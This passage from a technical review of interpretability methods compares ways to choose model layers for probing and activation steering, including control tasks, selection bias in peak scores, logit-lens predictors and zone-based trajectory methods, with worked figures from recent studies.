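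Layer 9 was also the shallowest layer searched. When the best layer is at the edge of the range, the true peak may be outside it. The paper concludes that the best depth is between 56% and 70% in all five of its models, but it tested no layers below 56%. The conclusion is well supported for Qwen-2.5-7B, where accuracy rises from 62.8% at 60% depth to 82.5% at 70% depth and then falls. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy is 55.6% at 60% depth and 56.0% at 65% depth, which is little evidence about accuracy at shallower layers.

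### Control tasks

Another weakness of accuracy is that a probe can do well by memorising, which may be easier at some layers than at others. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. In the control version of part-of-speech tagging, "dog" might always have the label for verbs and "run" the label for adjectives. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

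One study used linear probes for parts of speech to compare the two layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The study's baseline was an untrained network running on ELMo's word embeddings.

| Activations from | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2 but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. On accuracy alone, layer 2 looks hardly better than an untrained network. Layer 2 was not more selective on every task. When probes had to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, one of the two probe types was slightly less selective at layer 2 (6.2) than at layer 1 (6.7).

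Other researchers accept the need for a baseline but dispute the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although real text uses it as both a noun and a verb. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule, so the score also reflects how hard the information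 is to extract.

A control can use shuffled real labels instead of random labels for words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will help when it replaces a state in another run. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, separately for each task and layer. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

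In a layer sweep, the useful control tests for the most likely shortcut at every layer. If the real score and the control score peak at the same layer, the peak may come from the shortcut.

### The prompt can move the peak

Even with one measure and one model, the peak can depend on the task in the prompt. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) investigated why one group had found emotion in the early layers and another in the intermediate layers. They trained a logistic regression at every layer to identify a text's emotion from the activation at the prompt's last token, and varied the prompt. The results below are for Twitter posts in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

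| Prompt | Highest accuracy | Layers where it occurs | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 0.57 | 3–7 | 0.54 |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 0.81 | 25–27 | 0.79 |
| Instruction with examples | 0.78 | 24–26 | 0.75 |
| Longer instruction, no examples | 0.58 | 5–9 | 0.56 |

Adding a short instruction to name the emotion moved the peak up by about twenty layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar argue that the model then needs information about the emotion to predict the next token, so later layers preserve and strengthen it. Without the instruction, other information can replace it.

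The longer instruction, in the last row, complicates this account. Maheswaran and Desarkar wrote it with the same intent as the short one, to check whether the examples helped only by making the prompt longer. But its results look almost the same as those for the post alone. So an instruction is not enough by itself, and the exact wording, or whatever comes just before the last token, may matter as much.

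A larger study of a simpler task supports the broader point that a question can add a late signal. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models on questions such as what the last letter of a word is. They probed the final token of the question and, for comparison, that of a neutral sentence containing the same word. With the question, accuracy had a similar bump at about 10% of depth in every model, then rose again past the halfway point. This late rise was much stronger in larger models. The difference between the question and the neutral sentence grew with model size in the late layers but not in the first quarter of the network.

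The best layer also depends on the texts. Maheswaran and Desarkar also extracted emotion directions from pairs of texts, using the same type of prompt for each dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for surprise worked best at layer 15 on scenarios written by a language model and at layer 29 on Twitter posts. Two groups using different texts could both read at the peak in the same model and end up 14 layers apart.

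A peak can also be too broad to identify a single layer. On their dialogue dataset, with no instruction, probe accuracy in this model rounds to 1.00 at every layer from 16 to 31.

### Why the best score is too high

Every layer's score contains some error that depends on which texts or items were sampled. The highest-scoring layer is likely to be one where this error was positive, so its score overestimates how well the concept can be read there.

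Suppose five layers all have a true correlation of 0.72 with the valence ratings of 45 emotions. Fisher's transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Here the true value is $z = 0.908$ and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{42} = 0.154$. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.163 on average, so the expected peak is

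$$z = 0.908 + 1.163 \times 0.154 = 1.087, \qquad r = \tanh(1.087) \approx 0.80$$

Searching for the peak layer has added 0.08 to the correlation, even though no layer is better than any other. That increase is nearly as large as the 0.09 gap between Claude and Gemma on valence. With 46 independent layers, the expected peak would be about 0.85.

The real bias is smaller because the layers share a residual stream, emotions and ratings, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 between every pair of the five layers, the expected excess in $z$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.9} \approx 0.32$, and the expected peak is about 0.75.

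Measured biases vary a lot:

- With 800 examples per task and 12 layers per model, Acharya and colleagues found that the highest accuracy over layers exceeded the accuracy from held-out layer selection by only 0.001 to 0.019.
- *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that scores on test data differed from those on the data used for choosing the layer by 4.3% on average. They were lower in nine of twelve models.
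- In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models of brain recordings rather than text, choosing the layer on separate data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36 cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the final output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

So the bias may be too small to matter for a probe with plenty of examples. It matters more for a correlation over a few dozen emotions, or for a claim that one layer narrowly beats another.

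### Choosing a peak without the bias

The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and report the score on another set that played no part in the choice. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) emphasises that a test score becomes biased as soon as someone uses it to choose between options.

Bajwa and Poesio select their probing layer by cross-validation on the training data, so the choice cannot inflate the results on their evaluation sets. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a separate validation set. Both studies choose the earlier layer when layers tie. Acharya and colleagues divide the words into three groups and test each group at the layer that did best on the other two. Every word then contributes to the test score, but the chosen layer can differ between groups.

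Held-out selection works less well when there are few items. Splitting 45 emotions in two leaves 22 or 23 for the final estimate, which increases the standard error of $z$ from 0.15 to about 0.23. The two halves are also not fully independent if the researcher computed the principal components from all 45 emotions.

A permutation test can use all 45 emotions if it repeats the search for the best layer. The researcher shuffles the ratings among the emotions, computes the correlation at every layer, keeps the highest, and does this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose highest correlation is at least as large as the real one. Each shuffle has to be the same at every layer to preserve the similarity between layers. In his main test, Hollowell shuffled the ratings at layer 31 only, which was enough because he had chosen that layer in advance.

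Searching across layers considerably raises the correlation needed for significance. For 45 items and one layer, a correlation of about 0.29 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For 46 independent layers the threshold would be about 0.47, and for real layers it lies somewhere in between. Hollowell's peak of 0.749 for valence would pass easily. But the test only rules out that the ratings and the component are unrelated, and the 0.749 itself is still likely to be a little too high.

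Researchers should publish the score at every layer. The full curve shows whether the peak is a spike or part of a plateau, and whether it lies at the edge of the range searched. It also lets readers with a different measure or a preset depth look up the value they need. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, the three best candidate layers of Mistral 7B differ by only 0.0006, so which one scores highest is almost uninformative. Repeating the search on resampled items would show how much the best layer varies, and the study could then report a range of layers instead of one.

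## The case for choosing the layer by its effect on the output

Probe scores show at which layers a probe can decode a concept, but later layers may not use that information, or may use something else in the residual stream that varies with it. Researchers test for this by steering. They add the direction at one layer at a time, measure how much the output changes, and keep the layer where it changes most.

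Choosing the layer by its effect on the output makes most sense for claims about behaviour. For a claim that a direction makes the model flatter its users, a layer where adding the direction has no effect is the wrong one to study, even if a probe works well there. But successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction, because an added vector can change the output by a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary text.

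### The search

A full search goes like this:

1. Extract a direction $d_\ell$ at every layer from one set of texts.
2. Add $\alpha d_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ while the model answers a separate set of validation prompts. Try each layer on its own, with several values of $\alpha$.
3. For each combination, measure how far the output moves towards the concept and how much the steering damages everything else.
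4. Discard the combinations that do too much damage, keep the one with the largest effect, and test it on new prompts, because the winning score is biased upwards in the same way as a peak probe score.

Researchers measure the damage from steering in several ways. One is perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under a language model, so it rises when steering garbles the output. They also repeat general knowledge tests with steering on, or measure how much steering changes the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They usually measure this change with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

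*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) divides the effect by the KL divergence and calls the result steering efficiency. This ratio is a poor way to choose what to keep, because it can favour interventions that do almost nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, a direction for even versus odd numbers raised the probability of the target word by only 0.006 but had an efficiency of 3.4. A direction for continents raised it by 0.198 but had a slightly lower efficiency of 3.3. Maximising the effect within a set limit on the damage avoids this problem.

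With 32 layers, five values of $\alpha$ and 100 validation prompts, the search takes 16,000 steered runs. That is feasible for one concept in a small model. Searching for several layers to steer at once is harder, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three out of 32. Several groups have therefore looked for a quantity that predicts the best layer without steering.

### Predicting the layer from the output matrix

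Billa's predictor uses the last step of the model's own computation. After the final layer, the model normalises the stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies this step to the stream at an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. For $N$ prompts, each with a correct next token $t_i$, Billa defines

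$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v \left(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\right)_v = t_i\right]$$

This measure is the share of prompts for which the top token at layer $\ell$ is already the correct answer. Computing it takes one run per prompt and no training.

The main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered 0 to 25, and five sets of prompts, one of which contains sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For each set, Billa picked one answer, such as "November", and used the difference of means between prompts with that answer and all the others as the direction. He added this direction to the other prompts and measured the rise in the probability of the chosen answer. Across the 26 layers, the rank correlation between $A_{\text{lin}}$ and this rise was between 0.72 and 0.87 in every set. With three of the sets and four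 models, the correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.93.

Billa explains the correlation by treating the rest of the model as roughly linear. Adding $d$ then changes the logits by about $W_U d$ (ignoring the normalisation), and steering works if $W_U d$ is large for the target token. In Gemma-2-2B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ is zero for all five sets up to layer 15 and rises steeply between layers 18 and 24, so the middle layer, a common default for steering, is too early. Adding a direction from London to Paris at layer 13 had no effect on the model's completions, but adding it at layer 22 made the model write that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris.

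The table below gives the rise in the target's probability at layers chosen by four methods.

| Prompts | Exhaustive search | Highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Always layer 24 | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

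Using $A_{\text{lin}}$ to choose the layer gives the best layer or comes very close every time. But always steering at layer 24 does almost as well, and gets 79% of the largest possible effect in its worst case. Both $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect increase with depth, so any quantity that increases with depth would show some of this correlation with the steering effect. After adjusting for layer number, Billa still finds a correlation of 0.51 over all five sets together, though for geography alone it is 0.37 and not significant.

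The $A_{\text{lin}}$ column also excludes the final layer. In another comparison that included it, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was highest at the final layer for geography, where the effect was only 0.1% of the best. The directions for word changes and analogies are also uncertain, because only four word-change prompts and three analogy prompts had the chosen answer.

$A_{\text{lin}}$ may be more useful for deciding whether to try steering. Billa built 25 further sets with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia. For the 23 or 24 sets he could test in each model, he compared the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ with the largest steering effect. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Sets that score near zero on both measures account for some of this correlation. Among sets where $A_{\text{lin}}$ exceeds 0.1, it falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stays between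 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

All these tests use single-token answers, and the method may pick poor layers for traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ is zero for at least the first 70% of the layers (roughly up to layer 22). Yet in the chat version of the same model, all three of Bajwa and Poesio's behaviours responded best to steering in the first half of the network. A plausible reason is that no single token expresses deception, so later layers have to turn the direction into suitable words, and few layers remain to do this when the vector is added at layer 25.

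### Probes that succeed where steering fails

The table's last column comes from a logistic regression probe. The probe's accuracy was above 93% at every layer from 0 to 25 for all five sets of prompts, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that researchers cannot use probe accuracy to choose where to steer. He argues that a probe can always separate two groups in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

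That explanation doesn't quite fit, because he measured accuracy by cross-validation, and a probe that fits noise does badly on prompts it hasn't seen. A simpler explanation is that the groups were very unequal in size. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the answer "November". If the probe's task was to pick these out, as the set-up suggests, a probe that always answers "no" would be right 97.7% of the time. Such a probe would score 88% for arithmetic and 90% for geography. An accuracy of 93% is therefore weak evidence that the early layers contain the concept. Moreover, in arithmetic, steering at the probe's best layer gave 87% of the maximum effect.

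A second probe provides better evidence. Billa trained a small network to adjust the activation before the unembedding matrix reads it, so the probe had to predict the exact token out of about 256,000. It was 91% accurate for sequences at layer 5, far below the layers where steering works. Even this probe might itself have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday, the kind of shortcut Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are meant to expose.

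Refusal involves no such lookup. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, a refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests with 65% to 88% accuracy at layers 0 to 2, but steering there had either no effect or the wrong one. A concept can therefore be partly decodable at layers before those where steering works. From layer 8 upwards, both separation and steering were strong, and the rank correlation between them was 0.945 over the eight layers where Billa tried steering. For refusal, then, choosing the layer with the best separation would have given a good layer for steering.

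### LayerNavigator

In *LayerNavigator*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) predict good steering layers from the activations that researchers already have from extracting the directions. They point out that single layers are easy to test on held-out data, but that steering one layer has a limited effect and testing every combination of layers is impractical. They score each layer by the sum of two terms, $S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell$.

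The discriminability $D_\ell$ measures how well the two groups of texts separate along the steering direction. With all the activations projected onto that direction, $D_\ell = B/(B + W)$, where $B$ is the variance between the two group averages and $W$ is the variance within the groups. The consistency $C_\ell$ applies to texts in matched pairs and is the average cosine between the steering direction and the difference in activations within each pair.

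For example, suppose the two groups average +1 and −1 along the direction, with a variance of 1 within each group. Then $B = 1$, $W = 1$ and $D = 0.5$. If half the pairs point exactly along the direction and the other half are 60 degrees away, $C = 0.75$ and the layer scores 1.25. The score does not depend on what later layers do with the vector, so it is a forecast of the steering effect, not a measurement.

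Sun and colleagues report better results than existing strategies achieve. An independent test was less favourable. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, compared LayerNavigator with a rival score of their own on yes-or-no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness. Their measure is the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that fits the trait. These are their results for steering at one layer:

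| Model | No steering | Random layer | $D$ alone | LayerNavigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

LayerNavigator beat a random layer in every model, but by only 1.1 points on average. When each method steered three layers at once, LayerNavigator did worse than random in Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B. $D$ alone did worse than a random layer in three of the five models.

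The weak result for $D$ conflicts with *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues), which reports that the discriminability index $d'$ reliably identifies the best steering layer. In its standard form, $d'$ is the distance between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For groups of equal size, $D = d'^2/(d'^2 + 4)$, so $D$ and $d'$ must rank the layers in the same order if both are computed from the same activations. The disagreement probably comes from differences in the models, the behaviours or the way of measuring success. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) also relies on separation, but less heavily. It steers at every layer where the direction classifies its own training data with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) above 0.7.

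Nguyen and colleagues' own score increases with almost the opposite property, how much the difference vectors vary between pairs of texts. It is the length of the shortest tree that connects all the vectors. They prove that if the spread within the groups grows while the averages stay fixed, their score rises and $D$ falls. Yet over the 15 combinations of five models and one, two or three layers, the standard version of their score beats LayerNavigator seven times, loses seven times and ties once. They report ten wins, but only by taking the better of two versions each time. If two scores based on such different properties do about equally well, neither can be capturing much of what makes a layer good for steering.

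Measuring the steering effect seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Nguyen and colleagues also ran W2S-Multi, which steers at each layer on labelled prompts and learns from the results which layers to use for a new prompt. It averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes, compared with 78.9% and 8.4 minutes for the standard version of their own score. But the second version of their score, which ignores the lengths of the difference vectors, averaged 81.5% over the same settings without any trial steering.

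### Why researchers often exclude the last layers

A search that scores only the output can select one of the last layers, where steering may just make some tokens more likely and others less likely instead of changing a concept. After the final layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain, so a vector added there shifts the logits in roughly the same way at every position, whatever the text is about.

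In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, rather than a difference of means, to find a steering vector that made a model solve more mathematics problems. They trained a separate vector at each layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the final-layer vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. The token closest to this vector was "To", and the vector mostly made the answer more likely to begin with that word.

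Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the final-layer vector was less effective and made "Step" more likely, but adding that word to the prompt also helped.

The effect is largely specific to the final layer. The vector trained one layer earlier worked better and acted mainly through the last MLP. Sinii and colleagues also compared the average change that each vector caused in the model's final activations. Any two vectors from the other layers caused similar changes, with a cosine of at least 0.75, while the change from the final-layer vector had a cosine of about 0.21 with theirs.

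Work on refusal directions has used a filter that drops every candidate from the last fifth of the layers. In Billa's experiments, this filter would have removed the best layer for all five sets of prompts, because each was layer 22, 23 or 24 of 26. It would also have removed layers 33 to 35, the last three in Qwen 3B, which Nguyen and colleagues' second version chose for conscientiousness. Steering those layers gave the fitting answer a probability of 84.9%, compared with 51.6% for LayerNavigator's layers 21 to 23.

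Both of those studies scored a one-word answer, where the researcher may only want to make a word more likely. For a trait that should show throughout a long reply, excluding the last layers makes more sense. Another option is to keep those layers in the search and repeat Sinii and colleagues' check. If putting a word in the prompt achieves most of what the vector does, the layer is a poor place to study the concept.

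### Dose, prompts and metric

One objection to choosing layers by steering is that the best layer depends on the steering strength. The residual stream grows with depth, so in Gemma 2 27B a vector as long as the average activation at layer 0 is only about 2% as long as the average activation at the last layer. If a search used the same vector length at every layer, its results would partly reflect differences in the vector's strength relative to the activations.

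The remedy is to try several steering strengths at each layer, or to scale each direction by the gap between the two groups at that layer, as Bajwa and Poesio do. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), which studies steering with a single direction, finds that the effective layers differ greatly between concepts. Steering at a fixed layer can therefore look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists at another layer.

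The choice can also depend on the wording of the prompts. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, changed the extraction prompts with synonyms, misspellings and substituted words that were meant to preserve their meaning. When they reran LayerNavigator, the layer it chose moved by up to 17 positions. This was the worst case, under changes designed to make steering fail, and LayerNavigator chose the layer by its own score, not by the measured effect of steering. The result is still a good reason to include reworded prompts in the validation set and to prefer a layer that does well on all the wordings over one that is narrowly best on the original.

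There is no general rule for choosing the metric. Bajwa and Poesio's deception steering shifted the model's judgements much more than its own replies, so a search based on judgements could pick a layer that is useless for changing replies. Effect sizes can differ even within one paper. In one of Billa's comparisons, steering at layer 24 raised the target's probability by 0.350 for sequences and 0.243 for word changes. In another, the order was reversed, with rises of 0.157 and 0.386 at the same layer. A researcher can only choose the metric closest to the claim and report it with the layer.

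### Models that respond at no layer

A layer that works in one model is a poor guide to which layer will work in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods summarise worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, in a vector. The researchers inserted this vector while the model did the task without examples, and measured how much of the model's five-example accuracy the vector recovered.

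| Method and settings searched | Recovers at least 50% | Recovers at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors: layer only | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors: layer, strength and number of attention heads | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors: layer only | 69% | 35% |

The percentages are shares of all combinations of model and task, using the best settings found for each. The best layers varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but badly on average over all layers, so a fixed layer would often have missed the effect. These vectors are not differences of means, so the numbers may not carry over to concept directions. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared several steering methods on harmful requests, hallucination and bias, and found that both their relative effectiveness and their side effects on other behaviours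 differed between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

This variation is a reason to search for a layer within each model instead of reusing one chosen elsewhere. Searching also makes failures more informative. If no layer works at any reasonable dose, that is evidence about the model, whereas a failure at one preset layer could just mean that the layer was wrong. The variation also limits comparisons between models, because a model that doesn't respond at any layer has no best steering layer to compare.

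### Steering layers and reading layers

The best layer for steering may be a bad one for studying how concepts are arranged. For two of Bajwa and Poesio's three behaviours, the best steering layers were less than a third of the way up the model. If the same is true of emotions, a researcher who chose a layer of Gemma 2 27B by how well it steers the output would read emotions where the valence axis is much weaker than it is two-thirds of the way up.

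Steering and finding promising layers can work best with activations from different tokens. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* follows an established procedure for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. It averages activations over the model's whole response for steering, because the resulting vectors steer better. It uses activations from the boundary between prompt and response to find promising layers, because these show more clearly where useful directions emerge.

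A study that makes claims about both geometry and behaviour therefore needs two layers. It can report the geometry at a layer chosen for reading and the change in behaviour at a layer chosen for steering. The cosine between the directions from these two layers shows whether the steering vector is close to the one whose geometry the study describes.

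## The case for reading a band or a trajectory

A study that reads a concept at one layer and steers it at another already uses two layers. Some researchers go further and argue that any single layer shows only part of a longer process. A researcher who looks only at layer 15 can't tell whether the direction is still changing there, or whether the model separated the same texts along a different direction in earlier layers. The researcher can instead read a band of layers, or follow the direction from layer to layer to get its trajectory.

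### Dividing the layers into zones

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes a way to find the bands. He measures the signal at layer $\ell$ by the separation

$$S_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mu^{+}_\ell - \mu^{-}_\ell \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+}_\ell + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-}_\ell\right)}}$$

where $\Sigma^{+}_\ell$ and $\Sigma^{-}_\ell$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups of activations. The numerator is the length of the difference of means, and the denominator is the typical distance between a text and its own group's average. Dividing by this spread stops the score from rising just because the residual stream grows.

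The separation curve often has several peaks. Henry's method cuts the layers at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks, and each piece is a Concept Allocation Zone. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the curve for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12, so the concept has two zones. Reading only at the highest peak would miss the one at layer 4.

Every layer belongs to a zone, because the first zone starts at layer 0 and the last one ends at the final layer. A zone scores higher if its peak stands out, if the activations there vary mostly along one axis, and if the zone is wide. But a zone can be too wide to help anyone choose a layer, as in GPT-2 XL, where the only zone for causation covers all 48 layers.

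Henry published seven predictions on his own website in April 2026, before running the full analysis, and tested them with seven concepts on subsets of 35 models. The paper's first version, from May 2026, counted one as supported and another as partially supported. The August revision confirms none.

| Prediction | Verdict in August | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a concept works best in the middle of its zone | Not supported | In several model families, removal worked equally well at any later layer and did least damage late |
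| Zones for different concepts come in a similar order in every model | Not supported | Median rank correlation of 0.05 over 29 models |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory | Only six concepts, and the author ranked their abstractness himself |
| Late loss of separation depends on how similar the concept's words are in the unembedding matrix | Not testable as stated | The prediction assumes one zone per concept |
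| Directions from matching depths align best between architectures | Deferred | Needs separate methods and controls |
| Early peaks reflect single words, and late peaks reflect combinations | Not supported | Cosines with word embeddings were about 0.02 at both |
| The number of peaks depends on architecture, not size | Indeterminate | Too few models |

A larger companion study by the same author, with 17 concepts, rates the first three as partially supported.

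The result for the order of the zones depends heavily on which zone represents each concept. The correlation of 0.05 comes from using the zone with the highest score. Using the zone with the tallest peak instead gives a median correlation of 0.43. Dividing the network into zones therefore doesn't remove the problem of choosing a layer, because any comparison of depths still needs one location per concept.

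The deferred prediction matters most for comparisons between models. It says that after a rotation aligns the spaces of two architectures, an early direction in one should match the early direction in the other better than the late one. In May, Henry counted this as supported because all 563 trials were positive. He has since withdrawn that verdict because a proper test needs controls that show whether a match is specific to the concept or would appear between any two layers at similar depths. The framework therefore does not yet justify matching layers between architectures by depth.

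### Following a direction through a zone

The companion method, which Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, also first published in May and revised in August, records what the direction does inside each zone:

1. Take 250 pairs of passages for a concept. The two passages in a pair have the same topic, but only one has the concept. Record the residual stream at the last token after every layer.
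2. At each layer, compute the difference of means and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction $u_\ell$.
3. Compute the separation at every layer and divide the layers into zones.
4. Within each zone, measure how far the direction turns at each step, $1 - |u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell-1}|$, and compare the zone's first direction with its last.
5. Keep the direction at the zone's last layer, called the settled direction. Test it at the next layer, called the handoff layer. If the zone runs to the end of the model, the handoff layer is the model's last layer.

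A Geometric Evolution Map records one zone, and a concept has an average of 2.21 maps per model. The cosine between a zone's first and last directions averages only 0.285, which is the main argument for following the direction through the zone instead of reading it at a single layer.

The method does not check whether a "settled direction" has stopped rotating. The May version described a threshold for detecting when rotation stopped, but according to the August version, the code never contained one. The direction counts as settled because the zone has ended. Of the 1,091 zones, 598 end before the last layer, so their directions can be compared with those at the next layer. In nearly half of those 598, the direction turns by about 32 degrees or more in that single step.

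### Whether the handoff layer is better

Henry tested the method on 17 concepts in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, 493 combinations in total. At one layer in each zone, he ablated the concept direction $u$ by removing the part of every activation that lay along it, $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)u$, and measured how much separation was left at the final layer. He counts the choice of layers that leaves less separation as the better place to read the concept.

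| Handoff layers compared with | Cases where handoff layers did better |
|---|---|
| The peak layer of each zone | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| A layer at similar depth for each zone | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |
| Randomly placed layers, in 13 models | 169 of 221 (76.5%) |

The first comparison favours the handoff layer for a reason unrelated to settling. The handoff layer never comes before the peak, and a later ablation leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the separation before the final measurement. The second comparison was meant to remove this advantage, and in that comparison the handoff layers did no better than chance.

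In the May version, this control seemed to confirm the method, with an advantage of 32.5 percentage points. But it compared ablation in every zone with ablation at only one control layer. When Henry used one control layer per zone, the advantage across the full set of models disappeared.

He concludes that the benefit comes from reading at a later layer, not from waiting for the direction to settle. But the control may be too close to the handoff layer to separate these explanations. His rule picks the nearest available layer, usually the one next to the handoff layer, and a direction that has settled at one is likely to have nearly settled at the other. The result is better evidence that the exact layer doesn't matter.

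Two other checks support that reading. When Henry chose the handoff layer separately from each half of the text pairs, the two choices matched in only 55.2% of cases. The handoff layer still beat the peak layer about as often when he chose it on one half and tested it on the other (83.6%) as when he used the same half for both (84.3%). When he used the directions to classify new passages in six models, the average AUROC at the peak and handoff layers differed by less than 0.006, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The simpler peak layer seems to work just as well for detecting a concept in text.

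He recommends keeping the maps for all of a concept's zones, but the evidence that this improves interventions is mixed. In three models, he tried every combination of zones for 42 concepts that had more than one zone. Ablating all the zones together removed less separation than ablating the best single zone in all 26 cases from Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating them all removed more in 13 of 16 cases. The combined ablations may have failed because ablating an early zone changes the activations in later ones, so the directions measured in the unmodified model no longer match them.

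The direction itself clearly matters. In the 472 combinations where ablating it reduced the separation at all, the average reduction was 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. But these results concern separation inside the model. Henry reports that in a pilot on next-token predictions, ablating at the peak did no better than ablating at a matched control layer.

A trajectory also needs a reliable direction at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, directions computed from each half of the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with at least 0.966 in seven other models. Henry therefore treats his results for the Gemma 2 family as uninformative and recommends comparing directions from the two halves before applying the method to a new model.

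Both papers are recent preprints by Henry, who ran all of these tests himself. He states that his research programme contains no independent test of the 69.2% result. The companion study reports 68.8%, but it reuses a subset of the same stored ablations.

### Reporting every layer

Researchers who say they used a band may have reported a result at each layer, intervened at several layers at once, or averaged the vectors over layers. Reporting each layer makes the fewest assumptions, because each result uses only one layer's vectors and the directions at different layers need not agree. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) plot the accuracy of their probes at every layer for three groups of concepts. They chose layer 9 because accuracy was close to its best there for all three groups. Hollowell's stable range in Gemma 2 27B, layers 27 to 34, also comes from results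 reported layer by layer.

A researcher can average the results over the band as long as the individual values are also available, because the average alone can mislead. For example, Hollowell's correlations with arousal were +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. Their average is 0.03, which would wrongly suggest that neither layer had a relationship with arousal.

### Intervening at several layers

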